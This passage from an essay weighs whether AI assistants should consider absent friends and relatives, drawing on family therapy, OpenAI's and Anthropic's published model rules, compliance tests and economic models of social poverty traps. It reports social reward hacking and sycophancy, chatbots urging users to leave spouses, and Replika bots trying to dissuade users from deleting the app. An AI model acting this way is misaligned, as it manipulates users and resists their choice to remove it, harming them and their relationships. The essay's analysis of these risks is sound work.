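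The method's approach to abuse is harder to accept. Benjamin and Benjamin write that when a client cuts off abusive parents, the therapist must help her understand the far-reaching consequences and must not collude with her against the "bad" relatives. A skilled therapist might manage this over many sessions without weakening the client's resolve. That would probably not be possible in a few lines of text for Clara. There is also little evidence that the method works; Ducommun-Nagy still hopes researchers will validate its results.

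A therapist can also ask the other person, which an assistant usually can't do. One woman came to Doherty after a previous therapist told her, at the end of a single session, that her verbally abusive husband would never change. Doherty invited the husband in and found him more flexible than the previous therapist had suggested. Ann's assistant can only guess what Ben thinks from her account.

### The argument from scale

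Even someone who thinks Ann's friends may ignore Ben when they advise her might want an assistant to consider him. A friend who tells Ann to stay in affects only the people around her, while an assistant's default answer, the one it gives unless the user asks for something else, goes to everyone with a similar question. If one in a thousand of the nearly 50 million daily ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection led somebody to skip an evening with a friend, that would be almost 50,000 skipped evenings a day. That rate is invented, but no individual user would notice an effect of that size.

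Friends collectively give a lot of advice too, but their mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend whether to go out, and the friends' mistakes are as likely to tip people towards going out as towards staying in. Chance alone would typically leave an imbalance of about 1,000 evenings, the square root of a million. If one assistant instead answers all million, tipping 50.5% towards staying in and 49.5% towards going out, the expected imbalance is 10,000 evenings, and it doubles whenever the number of users doubles. LaCroix argues more broadly that wider deployment amplifies conflicts of value and imbalances of power.

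Human advisers can lean the same way. Doherty describes a period from the mid-1980s to at least the mid-1990s when many American therapists encouraged clients to cut off their parents, often because of supposedly recovered memories of abuse. Clients sent "goodbye" letters that their therapists had encouraged them to write. After successful lawsuits, therapists quietly stopped suggesting such memories. For some years, part of the profession gave something like a default answer, though nobody was in a position to set it.

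Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set an assistant's default answer by writing rules for how their models should behave, and they can change that answer for everyone with an update. They can also check it. A company could put Ann's question to its model ten thousand times and count how often the model encourages her to stay in, which no one could do with all the aunts in the country. Korinek and Balwit similarly point out that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in individual loan officers.

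The obvious objection is that each user still decides, and I think this is right about any single evening. Ann is the one who knows Ben, and she is free to ignore the assistant. If she stays in, it would be strange to hold the company responsible for what Ben missed. But the company's choices can still affect how many people stay in overall. If one wording leads 10,000 more people to stay at home than another, the wording made that difference even though all of them chose freely. The company can't avoid this by having its assistant never mention absent friends, because that is also a choice of default.

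The argument gives a company reason to examine its default, but not to change it in Ben's favour. A default that reminds people of their partners' feelings would reach every user in Clara's position, and its mistakes would add up in the same way. There is also something unattractive about a billion people receiving the same gentle opinion on friendship. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants, and acts on that judgment anyway, becomes a dictator, and a well-meaning company could do this in a small way. Multiplying the default's effect by the number of users also matters only if the default changes what people do, which has to be measured.

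### Four degrees of weighing

People who say that Ben should count may be asking for very different things. It helps to separate four of them, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Not urging withdrawal. The assistant doesn't encourage the user to see less of people, for example by running them down or by making itself hard to leave. It needn't mention them.
2. Mentioning how the other person may see it. The assistant raises the point once, and then helps with whatever the user decides.
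3. Suggesting by default that the user involve other people. The assistant proposes ringing, asking or inviting somebody even though the user hasn't brought it up, and she can say no.
4. Accepting a worse result for the user for another person's sake. The assistant knowingly gives her less help than it could, because helping her fully would cost somebody else too much.

Accepting a worse result is the only option that has to conflict with loyalty to the user. The other options might serve her well, as long as the suggestions are open and infrequent.

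Nearly every argument here is a reason for an assistant not to urge users to withdraw from other people. Gabriel and colleagues would object to a company that profits from Ann's isolation at other people's expense. The argument from scale is strongest on this point, because an assistant that only refrains from pushing people apart will seldom hurt anyone by mistake. Clara is the exception, since she may need to hear that she should leave.

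The therapists offer the best support for mentioning the other person's side. Doherty would want it for spouses, children and ageing parents. He asks much less for friends. He thinks people don't owe a friend years of work on a relationship that has become hurtful, and where there is no permanent commitment he asks only for a respectful goodbye. By that standard, Ben would be owed a phone call. He would get more consideration under multidirected partiality, because it extends to everyone affected, whatever the relationship.

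Contextual therapy also gives the most direct support for having assistants suggest by default that users involve other people, since its remedy, as Ducommun-Nagy describes it, is to get people talking to each other again. LaCroix would presumably first ask who helped set that default. But Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant aligned with its user benefits her when she asks and in the way she expects, so an unrequested reminder to invite Ben would need justification beyond her own wishes.

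Taken literally, the utilitarian benchmark in Korinek and Balwit requires a worse result for Ann whenever Ben would lose more than she gains. Their working definition requires it only where people broadly agree, as they do about a toddler's safety, and Gabriel and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion by appealing to rights. Contextual therapy mostly avoids the question by assuming that the giver will gain, an assumption Fowers and Wenger attacked. None of these views gives an ordinary friend a good claim that the assistant should serve Ann less well. Even if Ben were housebound and had no other visitors, people would agree more readily that somebody should visit him than that Ann's assistant should help her less well until she does.

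## The view that serving the user well already protects other people

People who hold this third view think Ann's assistant may rarely have to choose between her and Ben. She needs other people, as nearly everyone does, and she is fond of Ben and would be sorry to hurt him. So an assistant that serves the long-term interests she would still endorse after thinking them over will help her keep her friends. Ben then gets most of what he could reasonably ask for, and nobody has to compare his loneliness with her pleasant evening.

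The view is attractive partly for practical reasons, since an assistant that hears only from Ann has plenty of evidence about what she wants but is a poor judge of what Ben feels. The view also handles Clara's case well. Leaving a controlling partner serves her long-term interests, so the assistant can help her without first working out how much his loss should count.

But the two facts protect Ben differently, because Ann could meet her need for company elsewhere, perhaps in a choir, while her affection gives her a reason to see Ben in particular. That reason is only as strong as her affection. Economists can calculate how much she would have to care about Ben for her choice to take full account of his loss. AI companies' published rules rely mostly on the user's need for company.

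### An assistant that changes what its user wants

Ann says she is content, but an assistant devoted to her could be wrong to leave it there. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Engineers usually assume that people's goals are stable and exist independently of the AI that learns them, and that people's feedback shows how well the AI is meeting those goals. A long relationship with an AI can undermine both assumptions, because it can change what the user wants and how the user judges the AI. After a year of Thursdays with a patient, funny assistant that is never busy, Ann may want Ben's company less and rate the assistant more highly. Its developer could take both changes as signs of success.

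Kirk and colleagues call the danger social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Sycophancy is an example, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Users tend to prefer an AI that affirms them, so a developer who goes by the ratings may never notice a problem.

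Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with a user's goals while allowing for the influence that each has on the other. Kirk and colleagues base the aims of such an AI on a psychological theory of three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness, which is a sense of belonging and connection. Each need comes with a dilemma. The AI might satisfy Ann's immediate wishes or challenge her for the sake of her future self. It might help her decide things, or influence her so much that the decisions are no longer really hers. And it might ease her loneliness while drawing her away from people. It can do this directly, as when chatbots have told users to leave their wives, or indirectly, if someone used to a companion that never argues gets worse at compromise. Loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, so each could increase the other.

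Kirk and colleagues treat all three dilemmas as conflicts within one person. They include Ben in the third only as someone who meets Ann's need for connection, and they don't discuss what he needs from her. They leave conflicts between people to separate research on institutions, power and social groups, which they intend their work to complement. Gabriel had also led the earlier work on AI assistants that counted society as a separate party. Kirk and colleagues therefore give an assistant good reason to look beyond Ann's present contentment, but they don't claim that doing so would be enough to protect Ben.

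If a year of the assistant's company has changed what Ann wants, it is also unclear whether the assistant should serve her earlier preferences or her current ones. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help users recognise patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them", but admit that it is hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. Suppose the assistant shows Ann how many Thursdays she has spent with it. If the number shocks her, serving her well would also help Ben. If she doesn't mind, the view gives the assistant no reason to protect Ben, unless the year's conversations are why she doesn't mind.

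### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

OpenAI has a rule along these lines in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version added a section headed "Respect real-world ties", which instructs the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. It also forbids any relationship with the user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

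The section has root authority, the highest of five levels. Users such as Ann can't override it, and neither can a business that builds a companion AI or another product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also rules out overriding it through its own system messages. Most root rules concern things like catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking, so a rule about friendship is unusual among them.

OpenAI illustrates the section with four user messages, each with a good and a bad reply. In the message closest to Ann's case, the user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to all their friends, who they say never understand them. In the good reply, the assistant sympathises and says a little break can be fine, but warns that talking to nobody could leave the user feeling even more alone in the long run. It says friends who don't understand straight away may still care,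 and asks whether the user has thought of telling them how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. In the bad reply, the assistant agrees that people can let you down and suggests focusing on what the user already has with the assistant.

The good reply helps the friends quite a lot, because the assistant speaks up for them and proposes a conversation that the user hadn't suggested. But the assistant warns only about what the user would lose. It doesn't mention that the friends might be hurt, or that one of them might be lonely too.

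A second user is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The assistant should leave the decision to the user and ask when their feelings began to change. Telling the user to end the relationship counts as a violation. The boyfriend benefits if the user's doubts pass, but OpenAI's stated reason is the user's autonomy, which would be an equally strong reason not to tell the user to stay.

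The other two examples concern how the assistant presents itself. When a user confesses romantic feelings for it, it should answer warmly and say the feelings are okay if they don't affect real-life relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters. When a user says they are a little lonely tonight, it should offer to talk, without declaring how special the user is. In the example, it doesn't suggest ringing a friend. If Ann wrote the same thing on a Thursday evening, an assistant that followed this example would keep her company.

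The rule seems to have survived later revisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to the document after October 2025 and mention no change to this section in either. The first, which OpenAI announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The second, in August 2026, clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and made several unrelated changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. OpenAI also trains it not to present itself to users under 18 as a substitute for real-world relationships.

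### An assistant with no agenda of its own

The next part of the *Model Spec*, "Don't have an agenda", seems to conflict with this. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own ends by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively, and encouraging someone to talk to their friends looks like a gentle form of steering.

OpenAI can reconcile the two through a third rule, "No other objectives", which lets the assistant pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. The *Model Spec* is one source of those instructions, so supporting people's ties is OpenAI's published aim rather than one the model adopted by itself. Lange might still object, since he thinks a company shouldn't change an existing assistant to suit its own idea of what is good for users. OpenAI would presumably answer that the update only made longstanding goals more explicit.

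The ban on an agenda still limits how the assistant may support the user's relationships. If Ann asks for the case for and against giving up her Thursdays, it can't play down the fact that she finds Ben tiring. It also can't act as an enforcer of morality or intervene without being asked. OpenAI gives the example of a user having difficulties with a peer. The assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer, but must never message them on its own initiative.

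OpenAI also rejects the idea that its models should add up everybody's welfare. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The post also points to a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time online that doesn't benefit the user, which removes one motive for keeping Ann at home.

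OpenAI tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and for the flourishing of humanity. So if Ann asks for help cancelling dinner at six o'clock, the assistant can presume that she would rather not hurt Ben, and word the message accordingly. But it should drop this presumption if anything she says or implies contradicts it, so Ben loses the benefit if Ann is less kind than the assistant presumed.

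### What Anthropic's constitution adds

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers much of the same ground but explains more of its reasons. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code and has no wish to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. Anthropic regards fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a sign of real care.

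All of this protects the user, much as OpenAI's rule does. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in how it asks Claude to treat everyone else. Claude acts on instructions from what Anthropic calls its "principals", meaning Anthropic itself, businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude doesn't take orders from other people it encounters, but should still treat them with decency and care where appropriate. This would help Ben if Claude were writing to him for Ann, but it helps him less when he isn't part of the conversation and doesn't know about it.

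The constitution's guidance on harm also covers people other than the user. When Claude decides whether to help with something, Anthropic wants it to consider how severe and reversible any harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who had consented. Ben has not consented to losing his Thursdays, so his loss could count even if Ann were indifferent to it, whereas on the pure form of this third view it could not. Anthropic also places ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. The difference may be small in Ben's case, because the loss is mild, Ann is free to cause it, and Anthropic warns Claude against moralising. It would be larger if the absent person stood to lose more.

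Other companies may not be aiming at a user's considered interests. If Ann's companion is built to serve someone else's interests, the argument that hers will protect Ben does not apply. Kirk and colleagues doubt that some makers of companion AIs give priority to the risk of social reward hacking. They quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them, and note that Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

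### Whom OpenAI's rule protects, and what its tests measure

OpenAI's section on ties protects the user's own capacity and desire for human relationships, and a friend benefits only as a result. If Ann were giving up people in general for the AI, the rule would fully apply and would help Ben among others. But if she dropped Ben and joined a choir, her capacity and desire for human company would remain intact, and the assistant could help her find the choir.

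The rule protects her mother even less. When Ann asks the assistant for a recipe instead of calling her mother, she hasn't formed a relationship with the AI, and she wants to talk to her mother as much as ever. An assistant could follow the rule perfectly and still replace thousands of such calls.

The published tests have the same limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results on the day the company released the new section. It covers what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, which includes signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In one sample exchange, a user prefers AIs to real people, and the assistant answers that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

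Automated graders rated the updated GPT-5 97% compliant on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. Human experts found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across all the sensitive topics they reviewed. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. If that share has held, it would be 1.8 million of today's 1.2 billion weekly users.

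OpenAI later extended this testing before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, adding simulated conversations of many exchanges, which can reveal problems that a single reply would not. Speech needs attention too, since *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that people sought company much more often when they spoke aloud. On artificial prompts designed to provoke bad answers, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode.

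These are large improvements in how the models respond to attached users. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the basic test checks for disallowed content about unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. A model could get full marks even if it helped Ann replace Ben with the choir and never suggested that she ring her mother.

Overall compliance scores are weak evidence about this particular rule. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the *Model Spec*, which is fewer than three prompts per clause. GPT-5 Thinking marked each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance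 or by real use. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their developers' published rules. All these tests grade the model's replies and don't measure whether users went on to see their friends.

### A son who is happier without the Sunday call

Daniel is 45 and rings his widowed father every Sunday. His father is gloomy and repeats himself, though he isn't unkind, and the calls leave Daniel feeling low for the rest of the evening. Hardly anybody else rings his father. Daniel asks an assistant whether he could just stop ringing.

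A good assistant might first ask whether Daniel would regret stopping, or suggest a shorter call, a call every other week, or taking turns with his sister. The third view is strongest here, because many people in Daniel's position would be glad of an arrangement they could bear that still left their father with somebody to talk to. But suppose Daniel has tried all that, stops ringing, and is happier a year later and ten years later. He has a wife and good friends. He has thought about his father's loneliness and minds it somewhat, but still prefers his Sundays free.

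The view then implies that the assistant should help Daniel stop, and perhaps help him write a kind letter. On this view, his father's loneliness counts only as far as Daniel minds it, and Daniel has already taken that into account. OpenAI's rule on ties gives the assistant no reason to resist, since Daniel's capacity and desire for human relationships are intact. His need for relatedness, in Kirk and colleagues' sense, is also met.

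Some people who hold this view will deny that Daniel is really better off. They can say that a good life includes doing right by one's parents, whether or not it feels good, and Kirk and colleagues do distinguish well-being as pleasure from well-being as meaning. But on this account, stopping is bad for Daniel because his father needs him, so defining Daniel's interests requires judging his father's claim, which is the weighing that the view promised to avoid. The reply also has the fault that Fowers and Wenger found in contextual therapy, because it justifies calling a lonely old man by the benefit to the caller, which is at best secondary to the man's loneliness.

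Others can consistently accept the result, but their position then becomes the loyalty view with a more careful idea of what loyalty requires. The result is easy enough to accept in the case of a friend like Ben, who has a sister and other people to see, but much harder in the case of a man whose son is almost the only person who rings him. Brownlee would say that Daniel may have a duty to keep in touch, at least until somebody else does, and that being happier on Sundays wouldn't release him from it.

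The most defensible course is to add the same exception for duties that the loyalty view needed. The assistant would serve Daniel's considered interests, but where he may owe something to a person who depends on him, it would say so once and then help with whatever he decided. This gives up the claim that serving the user's interests is enough to protect other people. But it burdens Daniel very little, and it fits OpenAI's rule against having an agenda better than silence would. Daniel asked whether he could stop, and it is relevant that his father has hardly anyone else. Leaving that out to spare Daniel's feelings would be the kind of selective omission that OpenAI forbids.

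## When the loss of someone's company is an economic externality

Ann is fond of Ben, and Daniel minds his father's loneliness somewhat. An economist would ask whether they care enough that their choices leave the people involved better off overall. Adding up the gains and losses, as a utilitarian would, requires a value for each outcome. Nobody knows these values for real friends, so we can only invent numbers to illustrate what the answer depends on.

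Suppose an evening together is worth 10 each to Ann and Ben. An evening with the AI is worth 11 to Ann, and an evening alone is worth 4 to Ben. If Ann chooses the AI, she gains 1 and Ben loses 6, so together they lose 5. If she ignored Ben's loss when she decided, it is an externality in the textbook sense. That doesn't mean she wronged him, because these numbers don't measure what they owe each other.

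Adding Ann's gain to Ben's loss assumes a common scale. Economists often measure both by what each person would pay, but then a rich friend's disappointment counts for more than a poor one's. A scale of well-being avoids this problem, but nobody has a way to measure Ben's evening alone on it.

Ben's loss also depends on what else he can do. If he has an AI whose company is worth 9 to him, he loses 1 and Ann gains 1, so the sum is zero. If its company is worth 11, they both gain, though it is then unclear why they kept having dinner together. A sister who lives nearby might replace Ann's company just as well. If Ben is housebound, has no other visitors and doesn't enjoy chatbots, an evening alone might be worth 1 to him, and he would lose 9.

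The total is the same if Ann stays in with a novel worth 11 to her. But suppose she goes out with another friend, Carla, who would otherwise have spent the evening alone. If Carla values company as much as Ben does, she gains the 6 that he loses, and Ann's extra 1 makes the total positive. If Ann stays in with the AI, the firm that runs it may make a profit on the evening. That profit also counts, but it would have to be worth 5 to bring the total up to zero.

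### Why Ben isn't like a shop that loses a customer

When a second bakery opens and the first has to cut its prices, the first baker loses money. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works through prices. A market failure is a case in which free choices leave people worse off overall than they could be. Economists don't count the baker's loss as one in a competitive market, because customers save what the baker loses on each loaf. Defenders of the loyalty view can say that Ben has lost out in the same way.

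The comparison may be fair as a point about rights, but the economics are different. Ann's company has no price that could fall, so no one else's savings offset Ben's loss. A baker in a competitive market also sells the last loaf for about what it cost to make, so losing one customer does little harm, but Ben was getting 6 more from dinner than from his next best evening. If Ann's company had a price, he would have offered up to 6 for it, and she would have had to weigh that offer against her gain of 1.

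The objection does hold for people who are paid for their company. A counsellor who loses clients to a chatbot loses fees, and the clients keep the money. That may be hard on the counsellor, but it is an ordinary loss from competition.

### Whether Ben could bargain with Ann

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often deal with externalities themselves. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who is entitled to what, they will find any deal that makes them all better off. Ann is entitled to stay in, but she would change her mind for slightly more than 1, and dinner is worth 6 to Ben, so any payment between 1 and 6 leaves both of them better off. If Ben had been entitled to her Thursdays instead, they would still have had dinner, because Ann wouldn't have offered more than 1 to buy the evening back.

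Friends rarely pay each other, but they often bargain. Ben can offer to cook, let Ann choose the film, or move dinner to Saturday. Such bargaining probably resolves many cases like theirs.

Payment can also make company less valuable, because the value of a relational good, unlike that of a loaf of bread, depends partly on the other person's reasons for providing it. If Ben suspects that Ann came for the lasagne, the evening may be worth only 7 to him instead of 10. A deal is still possible, because 7 is 3 more than he gets alone and Ann needs only 1. If the evening were worth 5 to him, he would gain only the 1 that Ann needs, and below 5 no deal would be possible.

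Bargaining also requires Ben to know about the loss and to admit that he minds. Ann's mother can't bargain over a phone call that Ann never thought to make. And some people would rather lose every Thursday with a friend than ask the friend to come.

### How much Ann would have to care

Ann may not need persuading, because she already cares about Ben. If *w* is the weight she gives his welfare relative to her own, dinner is worth 10 + 10*w* to her and the evening with the AI is worth 11 + 4*w*. She therefore keeps her Thursdays with Ben if *w* is more than one sixth. Most people probably give a close friend's welfare at least that much weight.

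However, a weight of one sixth is enough only because Ann gains so little from staying in. To take full account of Ben's loss, she would have to count his welfare equally with her own. At a weight of one sixth, she makes the choice with the lower total welfare whenever the AI evening is worth between 1 and 6 more to her than dinner. At one half, she does so when it is worth between 3 and 6 more. Affection therefore makes harmful choices rarer but doesn't rule them out, and a better AI can outweigh it. If an AI evening were worth 14 to Ann, she would stay in even if she counted Ben's welfare at one half, although dinner gives the larger total until the AI evening is worth 16.

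Ann also has to know what Ben would lose. If he says "no worries" and she concludes that he loses 1, she won't go to dinner even if she counts his welfare at half her own. Daniel knows his father's situation better. Suppose Daniel loses 2 by making the Sunday call and his father gains 8. Daniel would have to count his father's welfare at a quarter of his own to keep calling, and if he minds "somewhat", he may give it less weight than that.

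### A club of a hundred people

Bargaining and affection both work better between two people than in a crowd. Suppose a hundred people can spend Thursday evening at a club. An evening there is worth 2 + 10*x* to each of them, where *x* is the share of the hundred who still choose human company. The evening is worth 12 when everyone comes and little more than 2 when almost no one does.

Now an AI arrives that 15 of them value at 13 and the other 85 value at 11. The 15 prefer it to the club and leave. With 85 people left, an evening at the club is worth 10.5, less than the 11 they would get from the AI, so they leave too, although each of them preferred the full club to the AI. The 15 have gained 1 each and the other 85 have lost 1 each, a net loss of 70.

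The 85 have good reason to leave. If they had all stayed, each would have lost 1.5 instead of 1, and the net loss would have been 112.5. The AI reduces their loss, but the loss wouldn't have happened without it. The club is better for them than the AI only if more than 90 people come, so for a return to be worthwhile, the 85 would have to persuade at least six of the 15 to come too.

The first member to leave gains 1 and takes 0.1 from each of the other 99, a total loss of 9.9, but nobody notices a loss of 0.1. To stay for the others' sake, that member would have to value each other person's welfare at about a tenth of their own, which is low for a friend but rather high for a casual acquaintance. The 85 could pay the 15 slightly more than 1 each to stay, and each payer would contribute less than 0.2. But this is awkward to arrange, because somebody would have to collect the payments and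 every member would prefer the others to pay.

The example also shows how a survey could mislead. Suppose a researcher arrives after the club has emptied and asks each person how much better the AI is than an evening at the club. An evening there is now worth only 2, so the 15 report a benefit of 11 each and the 85 report 9 each. The researcher adds these up and concludes that the AI is worth 930 to the group. Everyone has answered honestly, but the group is worse off by 70 than before the AI arrived.

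The externality depends on how much people's enjoyment varies with turnout. The three clubs compared here are all worth 12 to each member when everyone comes.

| Value of an evening at the club | Value after the 15 leave | What the other 85 do | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 10*x* | 10.5 | Leave | −70 |
| 7 + 5*x* | 11.25 | Stay | −48.75 |
| 11 + *x* | 11.85 | Stay | +2.25 |

In the second club nobody follows the 15 out, so the club survives, but the members who stay still lose much more than the leavers gain. In the third, which might be a large choir that hardly misses a few altos, the AI does more good than harm. With these values for the AI, the total falls once the number multiplying *x* exceeds about 1.2, and everyone leaves once it exceeds about 6.7. We need evidence to know where real clubs and friendships fall on that scale, and whether people follow one another out of them.

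### Network effects when nobody owns the network

The club's dependence on turnout is a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gave economists a standard analysis of goods whose value to a user rises with the number of other users. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. In Ann's case, the old activity has the network effect, because dinner with friends needs other people to turn up and an evening with the AI doesn't.

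In *Network Externality*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1994) accepted that network effects are important but reserved the word "externality" for those that cause a market failure. They considered such failures "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented". They argued that some supposed network externalities are merely pecuniary, meaning they work only through prices, and that in other cases somebody owns the network or its members make deals with one another, so the chooser takes the effect into account.

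Ownership can do this in a pub. The landlord earns more when the room is full, so when numbers fall he has a reason to start a quiz or buy the regulars a drink. A club can do something similar by charging newcomers a lower membership fee. But nobody owns Ann's circle of friends or makes money by keeping it together. The objection is therefore strong for organised company but much weaker for friends and relatives.

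### How a society could get stuck in social poverty

The club example assumes that past attendance has no lasting effect, so if all hundred came back next Thursday, the evening would be worth 12 again. But a real club that has stood empty for a year has lost its treasurer, its booking and its members' habit of turning up. *Economic Growth and Social Poverty* (Antoci, Sacco and Vanin, 2001) presents a model that takes such losses into account. The model predates AI companions by many years but fits them fairly well.

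In the model, people divide their time between private and social activities. Social time gives them a relational good, a term that Antoci and his co-authors took from Carole Uhlaner, who used it in 1989 to explain why people vote when one vote changes almost nothing. The amount each person enjoys is

*B* = *s* × *T*^β × *K*^γ

Here *s* is the person's own social time, *T* is the average social time across the population, and *K* is the social capital inherited from the past. The positive exponents β and γ set how much *T* and *K* matter. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, Ben's free evenings are worth little to him if everyone else stays at home.

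Each person chooses between two ways of life. In the social one, they give a larger amount of time, *s*_H, to other people. In the private one, they give a smaller amount, *s*_L, and use the time saved to produce and consume a substitute for company, which has value *A*. The private life is better for them when *A* is greater than (*s*_H − *s*_L) × *T*^β × *K*^γ, the value the extra social time would have yielded.

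Two things then change over time. The first is *x*, the share of people who live socially. It follows the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*U*_R − *U*_P)

where *U*_R and *U*_P are the payoffs from the social and the private life. The share rises when social people do better and falls when they do worse, which is what would happen if people gradually copied whatever worked for others. Social capital follows

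d*K*/d*t* = *T*^(1+β) × *K*^γ − δ*K*

so it grows when people spend time together and otherwise wears away at the rate δ.

In an invented example, *s*_H is 0.4, *s*_L is 0.2, *A* is 0.24, and β and γ are both 1. If social capital stays fixed, its level determines the outcome.

| Social capital | Where people end up | Whether that is best for them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | All private | Yes |
| Between 2 and 3 | All private | No, all would do better if all were social |
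| Between 3 and 6 | All private or all social, depending on how many start out social | All social is better |
| Above 6 | All social | Yes |

In general, each boundary is *A* divided by some quantity, with the result raised to the power 1/γ. That quantity is *s*_H^(1+β) − *s*_L^(1+β) for the lowest boundary, (*s*_H − *s*_L) × *s*_H^β for the middle one, and (*s*_H − *s*_L) × *s*_L^β for the highest.

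The most troubling range of social capital is between 2 and 3. At 2.5, everyone gets 0.40 if all live socially. But anyone who switches to the private life gets 0.44, so people switch, and once everyone has switched, each gets 0.34. Anyone who then went back to the social life alone would get only 0.20. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does what is best given what others do, and everyone ends up worse off.

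When social capital can change, a rise or fall in social living reinforces itself. Suppose social capital wears away at a rate of 0.09, so that the stock holds steady if exactly half the population lives socially. Starting from a stock of 4 with 55% living socially, both the stock and the share grow. If 45% live socially, both shrink, and the smaller the stock gets, the more sociable people it takes to reverse the decline. The society ends up in what Antoci and colleagues call a social poverty trap, with more private goods, little social life and no reason for any one person to change. National accounts would record this as growth, since people now produce and buy substitutes for what they used to give one another.

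Whenever both end states are possible, the social one is better for everybody. Antoci and colleagues trace the traps to different causes, depending on a society's starting stock. If the stock is above the lowest boundary and universal participation would be enough to reach the good state, the trap is a failure of coordination, because everyone would gain immediately if they all changed together. If the stock is below that boundary, people would first have to endure worse evenings than they have now, so impatience also keeps them there. In some versions of the model, a society that starts with too little can't recover even if everyone takes part. When γ is below 1, the stock settles at a low or a high level. When γ is 1 or more, it either disappears or grows without limit, which is hard to take literally.

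An AI companion would raise *A*, the value of the substitute. Suppose *A* rises by half, from 0.24 to 0.36. The three boundaries then move up to 3, 4.5 and 9. A society with a stock of 4, where everyone lived socially and got 0.64, now falls in the range where each person does better by withdrawing. They all withdraw and get 0.52, which falls towards 0.36 as their old ties wear away. If *A* had risen above 0.64, they would have been better off even after losing those ties. In this model, as in Ann and Ben's case, a substitute does harm when it is good enough to draw people away from each other but not good enough to make up for the company they lose.

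The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that any country is in one. Antoci and colleagues call the trend towards more private lives an empirical question. They assume the private good is a perfect substitute for company, which they admit is optimistic. It is more striking, then, that people can still end up worse off. They also count work as a private activity, although many people get much of their company there. Most importantly for Ben, they leave out who the other people are. The formula treats an hour of Ann's company as interchangeable with an hour of anyone else's, so the model can describe the decline in Ben's social life but not that he misses Ann in particular.

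The same economists later found less bleak outcomes in *On the Possible Conflict Between Economic Growth and Social Development* (2002), where private wealth and social capital may grow together or move apart. The result depends on how much of each a society starts with, how time spent socially turns into social capital, and how impatient people are. In *Participation, growth and social poverty* (2008), Antoci, Sacco and Vanin argued that the risk of a trap is particularly relevant for advanced societies. Antoci and two other colleagues added steady technical progress to the analysis in *The Solaria Syndrome* (2010) and studied online social networks in *Online and offline social participation and social poverty traps* (2014).

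### Recent models that come close to AI company

Economists don't seem to have published a formal model of AI company itself, but *Living with AI Companions* (2026) makes the externality argument in words. It points out that relationships are reciprocal, so when users turn to an AI, their relatives, partners and friends also lose interaction and support. It adds that a widespread shift could weaken social capital, citing political scientist Robert Putnam's work on how participation sustains trust.

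*More connection, less community* (2025) provides some of the missing mathematics, though not for AI. It models how people form ties and how much they then contribute to something their whole community shares. In the model, technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off by reducing those contributions, and small changes in who is connected to whom can have large effects. This would fit Ann's case if her dinners with Ben also kept her in touch with other people on the street. However, the model concerns changes in ties between people, and an AI may simply remove a tie.

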